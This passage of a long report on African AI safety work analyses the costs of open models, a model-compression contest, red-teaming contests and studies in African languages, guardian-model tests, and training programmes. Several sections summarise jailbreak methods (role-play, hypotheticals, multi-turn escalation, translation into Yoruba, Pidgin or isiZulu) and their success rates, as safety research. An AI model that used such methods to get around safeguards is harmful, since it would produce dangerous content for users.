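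Their hardware estimates hold up better. They estimate $4,500 to $9,000 for a machine that can run a 70-billion-weight model, and $40,000 to $300,000 or more for second-hand equipment that can run the largest open models. The first range is consistent with the 42 GB of memory that a 4-bit copy needs, but it may already be too low because data centres are buying up the memory chips that desktop machines also use. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) reports that the price of one 128 GB desktop rose from $1,999 at its launch in February 2025 to $2,459 in January 2026, before the steep rise later in the year.

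The paper also suggests quantising "frontier-class" open models to 4 or even 2 bits to run them on consumer hardware. DeepSeek-V3, one of the paper's examples, has 671 billion weights. By the memory rule, they take up 168 GB at 2 bits, or about 200 GB with working memory, far more than the 32 GB on an RTX 5090, a top consumer card. A well-equipped student could run a quantised 70-billion-weight model, but the largest models still need data-centre hardware.

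A student can run even the largest open models for a day by renting hardware. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), by a benchmarking group at the Belgian research institute imec, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open model with 1.4 terabytes of weights. The model didn't fit on eight B200 GPUs, so the group used eight of the larger B300s. Eight B300s rent for about $56 an hour at the lowest price on overfeed.news, $6.94 per GPU. The group measured 122 tokens a second across 16 simultaneous coding sessions. At that speed, the student's 9 million tokens would take more than 20 hours and cost about $1,140. Short questions should run faster than long coding sessions, but a student who rents hardware for one of the largest open models may still pay more than the $396 that a closed model costs by API.

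### When does it pay to rent or buy?

In early 2025, a Brookings essay said that running DeepSeek-R1, an open model, cost about 3% as much as running its closed rivals. In the student's budget, gpt-oss-120b costs under 2% as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is a much weaker model. Ornn made a fairer comparison by matching models on their Intelligence Index scores. The cheapest open model that reached a given score cost roughly a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model, though at some scores a closed model was cheaper, and no open model reached the highest scores. Prices per token can also mislead, because models differ in how much they write. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

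Those savings come from open models that someone else hosts. Whether renting a GPU would save more depends on how busy it stays. An A100 rented at $1.35 an hour matches CloudGPU's price for gpt-oss-120b only if it generates about 2.2 million tokens an hour, or more than 600 a second. One person chatting with the model uses far fewer, but a large batch of prompts can reach that rate. Ornn estimates that running this model on an A100 under realistic conditions costs $0.29 per million output tokens, counting only the computing. At that rate, the student's run would cost $2.61 instead of $5.47.

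Running the model on a rented GPU saved $2.86 but took ten extra hours of work, worth $80. The student would have to repeat the whole test 28 times, producing about 250 million output tokens, to save that much. If a host charged half CloudGPU's price, the saving would fall to 12 cents a run, and the extra work would practically never pay for itself. The rent for an A100 also rose 20% between March and September 2026, according to Ornn.

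Buying a computer takes even longer to pay off. The $6,699 MacBook would have to generate about 11 billion tokens to match what CloudGPU charges for the same model. At 79 tokens a second, that would take more than four years of continuous use, not counting electricity. Sunk Cost's calculator gives 43.6 years for a 64 GB Mac Studio running a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B, although the result depends on how many tokens a day the user enters. Hardware became more expensive in 2026 while API prices held steady or fell, which moved the break-even point further away. Novaknown expects people to go back to owning their computers as paid plans deliver less for the same money, and that may still happen.

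The low end of Ireri and colleagues' price range for a machine to run a 70-billion-weight model is $4,500, which would rent an A6000 for 13,600 hours at $0.33 an hour. Buying would therefore become cheaper than renting after about nineteen months if a laboratory used its machine around the clock, but few do. aistack cites average use of 15 to 22% for GPUs that serve companies' own developers, and at 20% the machine would take nearly eight years to pay off. aistack's own answer on whether to buy GPUs is "probably not to save money", and it gives sensitive data and freedom from usage limits as better reasons.

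Paying a host for an open model is usually the cheapest way to run a text-only evaluation, provided the student has a payment card that the host accepts. Such a service doesn't allow interpretability work, or fine-tuning that the student wants to inspect and keep, so for those the choice is between a free notebook and a rented GPU. Renting a 24 GB GPU for 100 hours costs about $22, which is enough time for dozens of fine-tuning runs like the Zulu one if the student switches the GPU off when it isn't in use.

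## What have African researchers produced by working on open models?

The work began in 2019, when researchers at the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly African machine-learning gathering, founded Masakhane ("we build together" in isiZulu) to develop machine translation for African languages. Volunteers collected text in languages they spoke, trained models on it and put both online so others could build on them. *Masakhane* (2020), the group's first paper, lists its authors in random order as a protest against academic rank. Another early paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), has authors from universities in Pretoria and Kano, Google Research, South Africa's parliament and a college of dental technology in Enugu. Masakhane has more than 1,000 participants in 30 African countries, according to SEWF, a social-enterprise network.

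Masakhane researchers have since turned to safety. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) asked which languages to include in safety benchmarks. They considered how much text exists online in each language, how well models translate it, how many people speak it and whether a country where it is spoken has an AI policy. They rated 15 languages as fully ready, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. They rated another 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging, and placed the rest of Africa's more than 2,000 languages in the bottom category.

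The same report shows how far open models lag behind closed ones in these languages. Across seven tasks in English, Google's open Gemma 3 27B averaged 79.5 points and OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0. In 14 African languages, the averages were 52.6 and 67.0. Both models date from 2025, but such gaps are one reason African developers build their own open models.

InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024, is the best-known open model from African researchers. It covers Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa, plus English and French. According to *InkubaLM* (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024), all 2.4 billion tokens of the model's training text came from open repositories, and some of the examples used to teach it to follow instructions came from Masakhane's datasets. Training took 16 days on eight A100 GPUs, or 3,072 GPU-hours, which would cost about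 $4,200 at late-2026 rental prices. Microsoft provided the compute.

Others have built even smaller models. uctnlp's *MzansiLM 125M* covers eleven South African languages with 125 million weights, and *Pearl-Chat* (2026) describes a Luganda model with 8.5 million.

### Shrinking InkubaLM

From January to April 2025, Lelapa AI and Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, ran a contest to make InkubaLM smaller and better at Swahili and Hausa. Zindi's *Lelapa AI Buzuzu-Mavi Challenge* (2025) set three tasks: telling positive texts from negative ones, answering true-or-false questions, and translating from English. The scoring formula simplifies to:

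final score = task score × (1 − s/2)

Here s is the fraction of InkubaLM's weights that the new model keeps. A full-sized model with a task score of 0.5 would get 0.25, while a half-sized model with a task score of 0.4 would get 0.30.

About 490 people from 61 countries signed up for the competition, which offered $1,300 in prizes, and Zindi counts 118 of them as active. The five people who took the top three places were all African. Yvan Carré of Cameroon won, Stefan Strydom of South Africa came second, and a three-person team from Niger and Nigeria came third.

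Strydom explained his method on the forum, in stefan027's *2nd place solution* (2025). InkubaLM knows 61,788 tokens. One table turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a second table of the same size turns the model's output back into tokens. Together they hold 253 million weights, or 60% of the model, a share that *Lillama* (2024), a paper on compression, also reports. Strydom therefore started there:

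- He cut the vocabulary to 8,064 common tokens, which removed 220 million weights. The model spells rarer words out of smaller pieces.
- He halved the length of the lists. A table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers becomes 1,024 by 1,024, a quarter of the size. He chose which numbers to delete at random.
- He made one table do both jobs, input and output.
- In his smallest version, he also dropped the last two of the model's eight layers.

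He then trained the cut-down models on the contest tasks. The other winners relied more on distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The third-placed team's student had 177 million weights. Carré combined distillation with small trainable add-ons and quantisation. Quantisation leaves the number of weights unchanged, so it cannot have raised a score under this formula.

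Reports of the contest give two results that do not seem to match. Lelapa AI's *Africa’s First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller* says that InkubaLM shrank by up to 75%, and also that Strydom got it down to 40 million weights. The model card, Lelapa AI's *InkubaLM-0.4B*, gives the original size as 422 million, so 40 million would be a cut of about 90%. Strydom's post explains the difference, because he trained three versions:

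| Weights | Reduction | Task score | Final score by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105.5 million | 75% | 0.521 | 0.456 |
| 50.5 million | 88% | 0.497 | 0.467 |
| 42.1 million | 90% | 0.533 | 0.506 |

The 75% figure matches the largest version and the 40 million figure matches the smallest. Each entrant could nominate two versions for final judging. The smallest was Strydom's best by the formula, but he finished it too late to test it properly, so he nominated the other two.

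Lelapa AI's claim that the model shrank "without sacrificing performance" is harder to accept. The contest tested two of the model's five African languages on three tasks, and entrants trained their models for those tasks. A small model trained for specific tasks can beat a larger general model on them and still be worse at everything else. The original model was also weak. *Lillama* reports that it scored 29.2% on a Hausa exam with four options per question, where guessing would earn about 25%.

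None of this work was safety research, but a safety researcher who wants to change how a model refuses requests also has to examine its internals, alter its weights and measure what the change has damaged.

### The African Trust and Safety LLM Challenge

A year later, Zindi and the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, ran a contest on safety itself. From 20 March to 19 April 2026, entrants tried to make language models misbehave in African languages. The targets were models trained or deployed in Africa. *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) was open to anyone in the world and offered $5,000 in five prizes, from $2,000 down to $400. Each entry had to include the attack in its original language and in English, the model's reply, and labels for the type of attack and risk.

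One entrant, Yehoshua (2026), published a report, *Probing the Safety Frontier of African-Language LLMs*, on attacks against two open models: N-ATLaS, which handles Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and a Swahili version of Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma 2. Yehoshua ran quantised copies locally, which avoided API fees. Of the 15 attacks in the report, 12 worked in all three runs and the others worked in two. Yehoshua concludes that the weaknesses are built into the models' structure, but 15 attacks are limited evidence for that, especially as 11 were in Swahili and only one each was in Hausa and Igbo.

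The 320 participants submitted 42,329 attacks, and the organisers kept 4,216 for a public benchmark. *Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026) describes the process for the organisers. They first removed entries with missing information or an unsupported language or model. Software that compares meanings across languages then removed thousands of duplicates, including lightly edited copies of the contest's own sample attack. Two open models, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, scored each remaining attack out of 20, based on whether it was valid, whether the reply showed a real failure, whether the labels were right, and whether the attack was more than trivial. When the two models disagreed, Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet decided. The organisers then ran the attacks again and kept only those that reliably produced the same harmful behaviour.

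The leaderboard used a separate formula that weighted quality at 55%, diversity at 20%, reproducibility at 15% and effort at 10%. Only the best submission from each participant or team counted.

#### What the numbers say about skill

About 1,220 people signed up, and Zindi counts 295 of them (24%) as active, so roughly three in four never submitted anything. This probably has little to do with skill, because the active share was also 24% in the much more technical Buzuzu-Mavi contest. Many people seem to join free contests and then not start.

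Of the 320 participants who submitted attacks, 307 got at least one into the benchmark. Almost all of them could therefore make one of these models fail in a way that others could reproduce, though this may be due to the models' weakness as much as the participants' skill.

Only one in ten submitted attacks remained after filtering, but this is not the success rate, because filtering removed repeats as well as failed attacks. Participants submitted an average of 132 attacks each across a dozen files, and many uploaded several revisions. meganomaly does not report how many attacks were removed at each stage, so outsiders cannot tell how many failed and how many were repeats.

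#### Eight languages or eighteen?

tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) gives the number of languages as eight, while the organisers give eighteen, plus mixtures. The eight come from a list of "top languages" in GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. A third of the tests are in Swahili and just over a fifth in Hausa. Yoruba has 14.1%, Igbo 9.3% and Zulu 6.4%, while Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan have between 3% and 4% each. Together the eight make up 95%. The other ten languages and the mixtures share the remaining 5%, about 210 tests, so most of them have too few to support any conclusion.

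The four largest languages are also the four that Yehoshua's two target models handle, so the spread may depend on which models were available to attack as well as on where models are weakest.

The benchmark covers 39 attack techniques, most commonly role-play, indirect requests and hypothetical scenarios. The most common risks are harmful instructions and illegal activity, and unsafe medical advice makes up 7.7%. As tech.africa points out, the organisers published no failure rates for any model. The tests could not provide fair failure rates for the original targets, because the organisers kept only attacks that had already succeeded. The tests would be more useful for checking which known attacks still work on a new model.

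### Can AI judges read these languages?

The benchmark's quality depends on how accurately Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5 interpreted the text they graded. English translations helped with the attacks, but the rules did not require translations of the model's replies, even though the grades depended on whether those replies were harmful. Claude reviewed only the cases on which the other two disagreed, so if both misinterpreted a Yoruba reply in the same way, the error remained.

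Research on other AI judges gives reason to worry, especially outside Swahili. *TukaBench* (2026), another set of attacks in African languages, found that AI judges agreed with humans 80% of the time in Swahili but less than 60% in Yoruba and Igbo. Those two languages make up almost a quarter of the Zindi benchmark, or about 990 tests.

A model can be an unreliable judge even in Swahili. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family as one of Zindi's judges, by asking it which of two answers was better and then asking again with their order swapped. In Swahili, it chose the same answer both times in only 48% of cases. Zindi's judges graded attacks one at a time, so this fault would not have affected them, but a judge that reads Swahili well should not have it.

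Running a judge several times does not solve the problem. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a model mark faulty passages in AI-written stories. In Hausa, its three runs agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored only 0.08 against the human annotators when a match required marking exactly the same words, and 0.46 on a looser measure of whether it found the same type of fault. The humans also disagreed among themselves, so some of the gap comes from the difficulty of the task.

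The errors may be about culture more than grammar. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's marks with a human's on 1,238 responses. The two agreed closely on the quality of the Igbo, but on one measure of cultural content they gave the same mark only about 60% of the time. The human's average mark on that measure was 0.05, so nearly all of the human's marks were zero, and a judge that always gave zero would have matched more than 94% of them. Gemini, which gave credit for cultural knowledge that the human did not find, averaged 0.57.

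*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an AI judge agreed with a native Swahili speaker 95% of the time, though the comparison involved only one speaker. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers of ten African languages and found that it usually gave lower marks than they did, with larger disagreements in Yoruba and Zulu. AI judges can therefore be too harsh as well as too generous, and correcting for their bias requires knowing its direction.

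A narrower tool may do better than a general judge. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning mmBERT, a small open model, only to recognise when a chatbot has refused a request. The fine-tuned model scored above 90 out of 100 on African-language data, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70. But recognising a refusal is easier than deciding whether a reply is harmful. The Zindi benchmark would benefit from spot checks by native speakers, starting with Yoruba and Igbo.

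### UbuntuGuard

Many companies use a second model, called a guardian model, to read their chatbot's conversations and flag anything that breaks the rules. In January 2026, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues published *UbuntuGuard*, which tested whether such models work in ten African languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

The project started with difficult questions that Google had collected from 155 experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. Its authors, however, work at Brown University, Ohio State University, the University of Tübingen and ML Collective, an open research network, and none lists an African university.

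For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules that a chatbot should follow in that country. Two large open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot obeyed the rules and another in which it broke them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the African languages.

The team checked the translations by having a model score them and native speakers of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo review 20 examples in each language. The team used the results to set a minimum score of 70% for all the languages. Of 3,572 translated test items, 2,307 passed. Igbo fell from 388 items to 98, and an eleventh language, Tumbuka, dropped out.

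The team tested 15 open models, eight of them guardians and seven general-purpose. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses violations or raises false alarms:

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B, guardian) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
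| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| NeMoGuard (8B, guardian) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Nearly every model did worse when the conversation was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute this to safety training that relies on English. They also argue that larger models do better because their training covered more languages. DeepSeek's results fit that explanation, but gpt-oss-120b did eleven points worse than the smaller gpt-oss-20b when everything was in an African language.

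Poor translation probably explains part of the drop too. The rules were harder to translate than the conversations. Before filtering, Igbo conversations averaged 92% for translation quality, while Igbo rules averaged only 43%. Eleven of the 15 models did better with the rules left in English. A hospital in Lagos that wants a guardian model for Yoruba conversations would probably do better to write its rules in English, at least until someone repeats the test with rules written by native speakers. The English scores may also be unreliable, because Llama and Qwen models wrote the conversations that other Llama and Qwen models then judged.

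### Safe, or unable to understand?

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) used human judges throughout. The team was led from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, with co-authors in Kano, Pretoria, Europe and the United States. They compiled 400 harmful requests in English, including 228 new ones about specifically Nigerian situations, such as election rumours and ethnic stereotypes. They translated these into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and tested them on four open models and two closed ones.

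Two native speakers per language marked a sample of 2,160 replies. They recorded whether each reply was harmful and, separately, whether the model had understood the request. The two markers agreed well. The team measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team's values ranged from 0.64 to 1. The results for English and Yoruba were:

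| Model | Refused (English → Yoruba) | Harmful reply | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 (open) | 5% → 0% | 60% → 25% | 68% → 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% | 82% → 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% | 74% → 31% |
| Qwen3 32B (open) | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 99% → 8% |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% | 50% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% | 98% → 92% |

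Qwen3 32B gave the fewest harmful replies in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the requests, so counting harmful replies alone would have made it look like the safest model. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model that both understood Yoruba and kept refusing. GPT-4o mini understood enough to give harmful answers, and its rate of harmful replies more than doubled.

Azime and colleagues rate Yoruba as fully ready for safety benchmarks, but these figures show that most open models barely understand it. The models understood Pidgin, which shares many words with English, much better. Attacks also worked better in Pidgin, where all four open models except Aya 101 gave more harmful replies than in English.

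Some of the comprehension marks are odd. The markers credited GPT-4o mini with understanding fewer requests in English than in Yoruba, which can't be right. It refused 47% of the English requests and was marked as understanding 50%, so the markers may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. Yet Gemini refused even more often and scored 98%. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B was marked as giving harmful replies to 11% of requests but understanding only 8%. The team saw this model repeat requests word for word, and repeating a slur is harmful even if the model didn't understand the request. Each percentage is also based on only about 120 replies, so differences of a few points mean little.

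*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) is a similar study from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, run entirely through commercial APIs. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Single translated requests rarely got harmful replies, and only DeepSeek's model gave them more than 10% of the time. Automatically translated conversations that approached the harmful request over several turns succeeded 60% of the time on average, and native speakers who could adapt to each reply raised this to 76%.

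Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether an attack succeeds. But English needed no translation, and the success rate in English also rose by 15 points when people took over, so much of the gain probably came from the speakers' freedom to change tactics.

The two studies also disagree about single requests, since GPT-4o mini gave harmful replies to 41% of them in Yoruba. The difference may come from the language or from the requests themselves. Marx and Dunaiski translated existing requests, while more than half of the Cameroon team's dealt with new, Nigerian subjects. If local subject matter gets requests past the safeguards, translated benchmarks from abroad will miss failures that Nigerians would notice. Someone could test this by giving both sets of requests to one model in one language.

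### Skill gained, and work that closed models would have prevented

These projects show what people could do by the end, but nobody tested their skills at the start. Strydom may already have been an expert when he downloaded InkubaLM. He does credit the code from a textbook on building language models, though, and he shared some of what he knew with others. A competitor from the Multimedia University of Kenya, whose model didn't stop writing at the right point, asked under Strydom's post how he had fixed this in his own. Strydom replied with his training settings and pointed to a fallback in his code.

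The Zindi attack contest demanded less technical skill. A fluent speaker with a good idea could succeed without looking inside a model, although the rules required entrants to classify each failure and provide evidence for it, as an auditor would. The Cameroon study drew on a wider range of research skills: designing harm categories, working with annotators, measuring their agreement, and distinguishing safe responses from failures to understand. That last step required careful thought about what the numbers meant, which access to a model's weights would not have provided.

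Much of this work could have gone ahead without open models:

| Work | Where the people were based or from | African languages | Would closed models alone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzuzu-Mavi winners | Cameroon, Niger, Nigeria, South Africa | Swahili, Hausa | Yes |
| Zindi attack contest | Open to all countries | 18, plus mixtures | No, but it would have needed other targets |
| Abdullahi and colleagues | United States, Germany, ML Collective | 10 | No, but all 15 models tested were open |
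| Anyanwu and colleagues | Cameroon, Nigeria, South Africa, Europe, United States | Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin | No, but four of the six models were open |
| Marx and Dunaiski | South Africa | Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa, isiZulu | No |

Of the work described so far, only the compression contest required model weights, because nobody can delete half of a model that stays on a company's server. Interpretability research also requires them, and such work on African languages is just beginning. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) examines the numbers that Google's open Gemma 4 31B computes internally as it processes the names of cities, foods and landmarks. Subtracting one region's average from another's gives a pattern that represents region, which researchers can use to steer the model's answers. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) proposes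 restoring refusals in African languages by adjusting a model's internals, without retraining it.

Open models mainly gave the red-teaming studies lower costs and a choice of targets, though both benefits were limited. Anyanwu and colleagues ran two of their open models on an A100 and paid hosting firms to run the other two, and they say that API fees and limited access to GPUs kept them from testing more. The team plans to release its prompts, and the four open models will still be available to anyone who wants to repeat the tests.

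## What have short courses, camps and hackathons achieved?

Beginners don't have the skills to cut InkubaLM down to a tenth of its size, so they usually start with something shorter, such as an online course, a week's camp or a weekend contest. Most African programmes of this kind teach concepts and policy, and many participants never run a model. Google DeepMind's AI Research Foundations gives students open models to work on and is meant to reach far more people, but it is a general AI course with only a few hours on safety.

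### Courses of reading and discussion

AI Safety South Africa has run two AI Safety Fundamentals courses, each with more than 100 participants, in which small groups read set texts and discussed them every week. For mid-2025, it offered twelve-week courses on alignment and on governance, online and in four cities, and a ten-week course on the economic impact of AI. A teacher can cover governance, economics and much of alignment without using a model.

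Completion matters more than enrolment. AIS Collab Germany, which runs a similar introductory course with readings, discussion groups and optional projects, found that around half its participants stayed engaged throughout and about a quarter planned a long-term career in AI safety. At the same rates, of 200 people enrolled in South Africa, about 100 would stay engaged throughout and about 50 would plan a long-term career in the field.

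Strict selection can raise the completion rate. A free-standing virtual course on AI governance received 872 applications from 22 African countries and shortlisted 70 people, of whom 55 (79%) met its attendance and assignment requirements, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*. The course covered policy, ethics and communication, not experiments, and it admitted only the strongest 8% of applicants, who might have finished almost any course.

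Two Nigerian organisations with similar names run shorter programmes. AI Safety Hub Nigeria's *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety* describes APEx, a free four-week online programme for students and people early in their careers. Participants work through annotated readings and reflection exercises on alignment, governance and careers, then get individual coaching for applications to fellowships abroad. They don't use models, but the Hub hopes to bring to Nigeria bootcamps such as ARENA, where students write and take apart models, so that people can attend without travelling overseas.

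The other organisation, AI Safety Nigeria, first ran its monthly Learn & Launch training in December 2025, with volunteers and no outside money. Its funding request covers reading materials, mentors, refreshments and undergraduates' transport, but not computing. It has also started reading groups at two universities. Neither organisation gives participant numbers or results for its training.

Zambia's effort is smaller still. On 28 June 2026, the founders of AI Safety Zambia held an introductory meetup in Lusaka for students, teachers, programmers and people in creative jobs. They explained how neural networks learn, why chatbots make things up and what AI governance involves. One meetup can't teach anyone to do research, but newcomers joined a WhatsApp group afterwards, so the organisers now know whom to invite to the next one.

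Programmes like these would cost the same if no developer had ever released a model's weights. They can teach people the vocabulary to follow the research and introduce them to others who care about it, which a downloaded model cannot do, but they don't give people practice in running an experiment.

### Condor Camp's before-and-after survey

The Condor Initiative held a camp for 24 participants in South Africa in November 2024, after running three for Brazilian students. It planned seven days of lectures on technical alignment and governance, career workshops, short talks by participants, project planning and exercises led by visiting speakers. The plan does not name any AI model. The organisers' budget covered travel, accommodation and meals.

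Condor Camp's organisers reported on the funding site Manifund that they spent a total of $61,004, or about $2,540 per participant, but the items they listed add up to $66,436, or about $2,770 each. Hardware rental, which could have been for projectors as easily as GPUs, cost $472, less than 1% of either total.

The organisers asked participants at the start and at the end what stood between them and a career in AI safety. The percentages they published assume 25 answers each time, one more than the number of participants. Other questions in the closing survey had only about 18 answers (seven people made up 38.89%, for instance). If the question about barriers also had 18 answers at the end, the results look rather different:

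| Barrier | Before | After | Before, % of 25 | After, % of 25 | After, % of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 | 8 | 60% | 32% | 44% |
| Lack of contacts | 11 | 9 | 44% | 36% | 50% |
| Unclear career path | 11 | 8 | 44% | 32% | 44% |
| Funding | 5 | 10 | 20% | 40% | 56% |

On the second reading, the improvements in contacts and career path disappear, and worry about funding rises even more steeply. Only knowledge and worry about funding change in the same direction on both readings.

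Even those two changes rest on a few people's answers. If five participants started to worry about funding and none stopped, a split that lopsided would happen by chance one time in 16 (2 × ½⁵), assuming each change of mind was equally likely to go either way. If seven stopped worrying about knowledge and none started, the chance would be one in 64. The report gives only totals, so some participants may have moved in the opposite direction, which would weaken both results.

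Participants may have worried more about money after the camp because they had spent a week with people who work in AI safety and learned how few salaries there are. Students who have never looked for a job in the field have little reason to worry about who pays for one, and the camp may have left them feeling both better informed and more worried. The original budget set aside $8,000 for participants' projects after the camp, but the list of actual spending contains no such grants.

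#### Why a comparison group matters

Few people change their minds about a career barrier in an ordinary week, so the camp probably caused some of these changes, but it is hard to tell which part of it did. A good reading list might have reassured people just as well at almost no cost. Testing that would require a similar group that got the reading list instead of the camp. The survey also asked participants how they felt about their knowledge without testing it, and liking the hosts may have influenced their answers. Participants rated the camp 4.71 out of 5, but their average rating was 4.06 when they compared it with similar programmes for talented students.

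What participants did afterwards is better evidence. Eight applied for entry-level positions. All of them passed the first screening, and two got further. Six participants set up AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Two took part in evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group, which is the only recorded outcome that clearly involved testing models.

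The missing comparison group matters more here because the camp chose students who were already curious about AI safety, and some of them would have applied for positions anyway. When the organisers surveyed participants after their latest Brazilian camp, 82% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that they would have achieved similar things without it. This is some evidence that the camp helped, but people are not good at judging how their lives would have gone otherwise.

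A popular programme could measure its effect by admitting applicants at random. The governance course had 872 applicants, so it could have shortlisted 140 equally suitable people and drawn lots to admit 70 of them. A year later, the organisers would ask all 140 whether they had run an experiment, published anything or found work in the field. If 20 of those admitted had done so, compared with 10 of those turned away, the course would account for about 10 of the 20. The extra work would be one more survey, though the organisers would have to follow up with rejected applicants to get answers.

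### A weekend of research

The non-profit Apart Research ran the Global South AI Safety Hackathon from 19 to 21 June 2026, with hubs in 17 cities across Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical safety, security, responsible AI or governance, and they submitted 216 reports.

Five of the hubs were in Africa. In Johannesburg, AI Safety South Africa's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* invited people to work on policy and evaluations for the harms most likely to occur in African settings, and offered free meals and a chance to win $1,000. Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon Lusaka* was open to complete newcomers and people who already built AI systems.

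The organiser of the Colombian hub published the rankings by city, in Gelves (2026), *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. The African hubs did as follows:

| Hub | Projects | In the top 10% | In the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Johannesburg | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Harare | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Lusaka | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dodoma | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 32 | 3 | 6 |

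Of the 32 projects from African teams, three ranked in the top tenth and six in the top fifth, about what would be expected if these teams were as good as everyone else. None reached the top 5%, where one or two might have been expected, but with so few projects that could easily be chance. A Cape Town project earned an honourable mention.

Apart reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. None of the winners came from an African hub city, so Africa's winning team must have worked elsewhere, most likely online. Because Africa's place was reserved, the win doesn't show how the project compared with winners from other regions.

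The hackathon did not depend on open models either. Teams could choose a governance topic and run no model, or test a chatbot by sending it text through an API. In Mexico, where AI Safety México ran two hubs, one team tested how models respond to regional slang. But the Mexican project that Apart selected for its longer fellowship dealt with national sovereignty and regulation.

Beginners seem to vary a lot in what they can manage in a weekend. No Mexican participant had previous research experience in AI safety, and one of their 19 projects reached the top 20%, compared with about four for an average group of that size. Most people at the Bogotá hub were also beginners, but six of its eleven projects reached the top 20%. Gelves believes that Bogotá was the only hub with expert mentors available all weekend. Access to models can't explain the difference, since teams in both countries could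 download the same ones. Mentoring might, but Bogotá may also have attracted stronger teams, since 179 people applied and 33 of them turned up.

The event was cheap, at about $35 per person in Mexico and $104 in Bogotá. In Bogotá, 14 of the 16 survey respondents (88%) said they were now trying to move into AI safety work. Gelves advises taking this figure "with a pinch of salt". The share would be 42% if none of the 17 attendees who didn't answer were doing so.

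Many of the Mexican participants arrived expecting to build a product, and the mentors had to teach them to ask a research question instead, during a three-hour practice contest on the first day. The lesson is modest but useful, and people who have only downloaded a model may never learn it.

### AI Research Foundations

AI Research Foundations is meant to reach thousands of students, far more than a camp for 24 people, by training their lecturers. Google DeepMind developed its eight online courses with University College London and offers them free to anyone. *Broadening advanced AI education across Africa* (Eusebe and Yeh, 2026) announced $4 million from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, to bring the courses into African classrooms. The money went to the FATE Foundation in Nigeria, which manages the programme with the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS).

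The programme is due to cover 30 universities by 2028, with ten each in Nigeria and South Africa, six in Kenya and four in Ghana, according to AIMS South Africa's *An AI curriculum, taught by Africa's own lecturers*. The programme is for science and engineering students in their last two years. The first seven courses take about 38 hours online, and the final project takes at least another 20.

#### How training lecturers multiplies reach

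Each university nominates lecturers and teaching assistants, who first complete four of the courses online, which takes about 18 hours, and then attend a five-day workshop. AIMS South Africa's *AIMS Pilot Workshop* describes participants hearing lectures, doing practical exercises and adapting examples and datasets for their own students. They also explain concepts to one another and deliver part of a lecture, with feedback each time. The programme pays for flights, rooms and meals, and participants bring their own laptops. Afterwards they teach the course at their university and supervise student projects.

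The reach of such a scheme comes from a multiplication:

students who finish = lecturers trained × share who go on to teach × students per lecturer × share of students who finish

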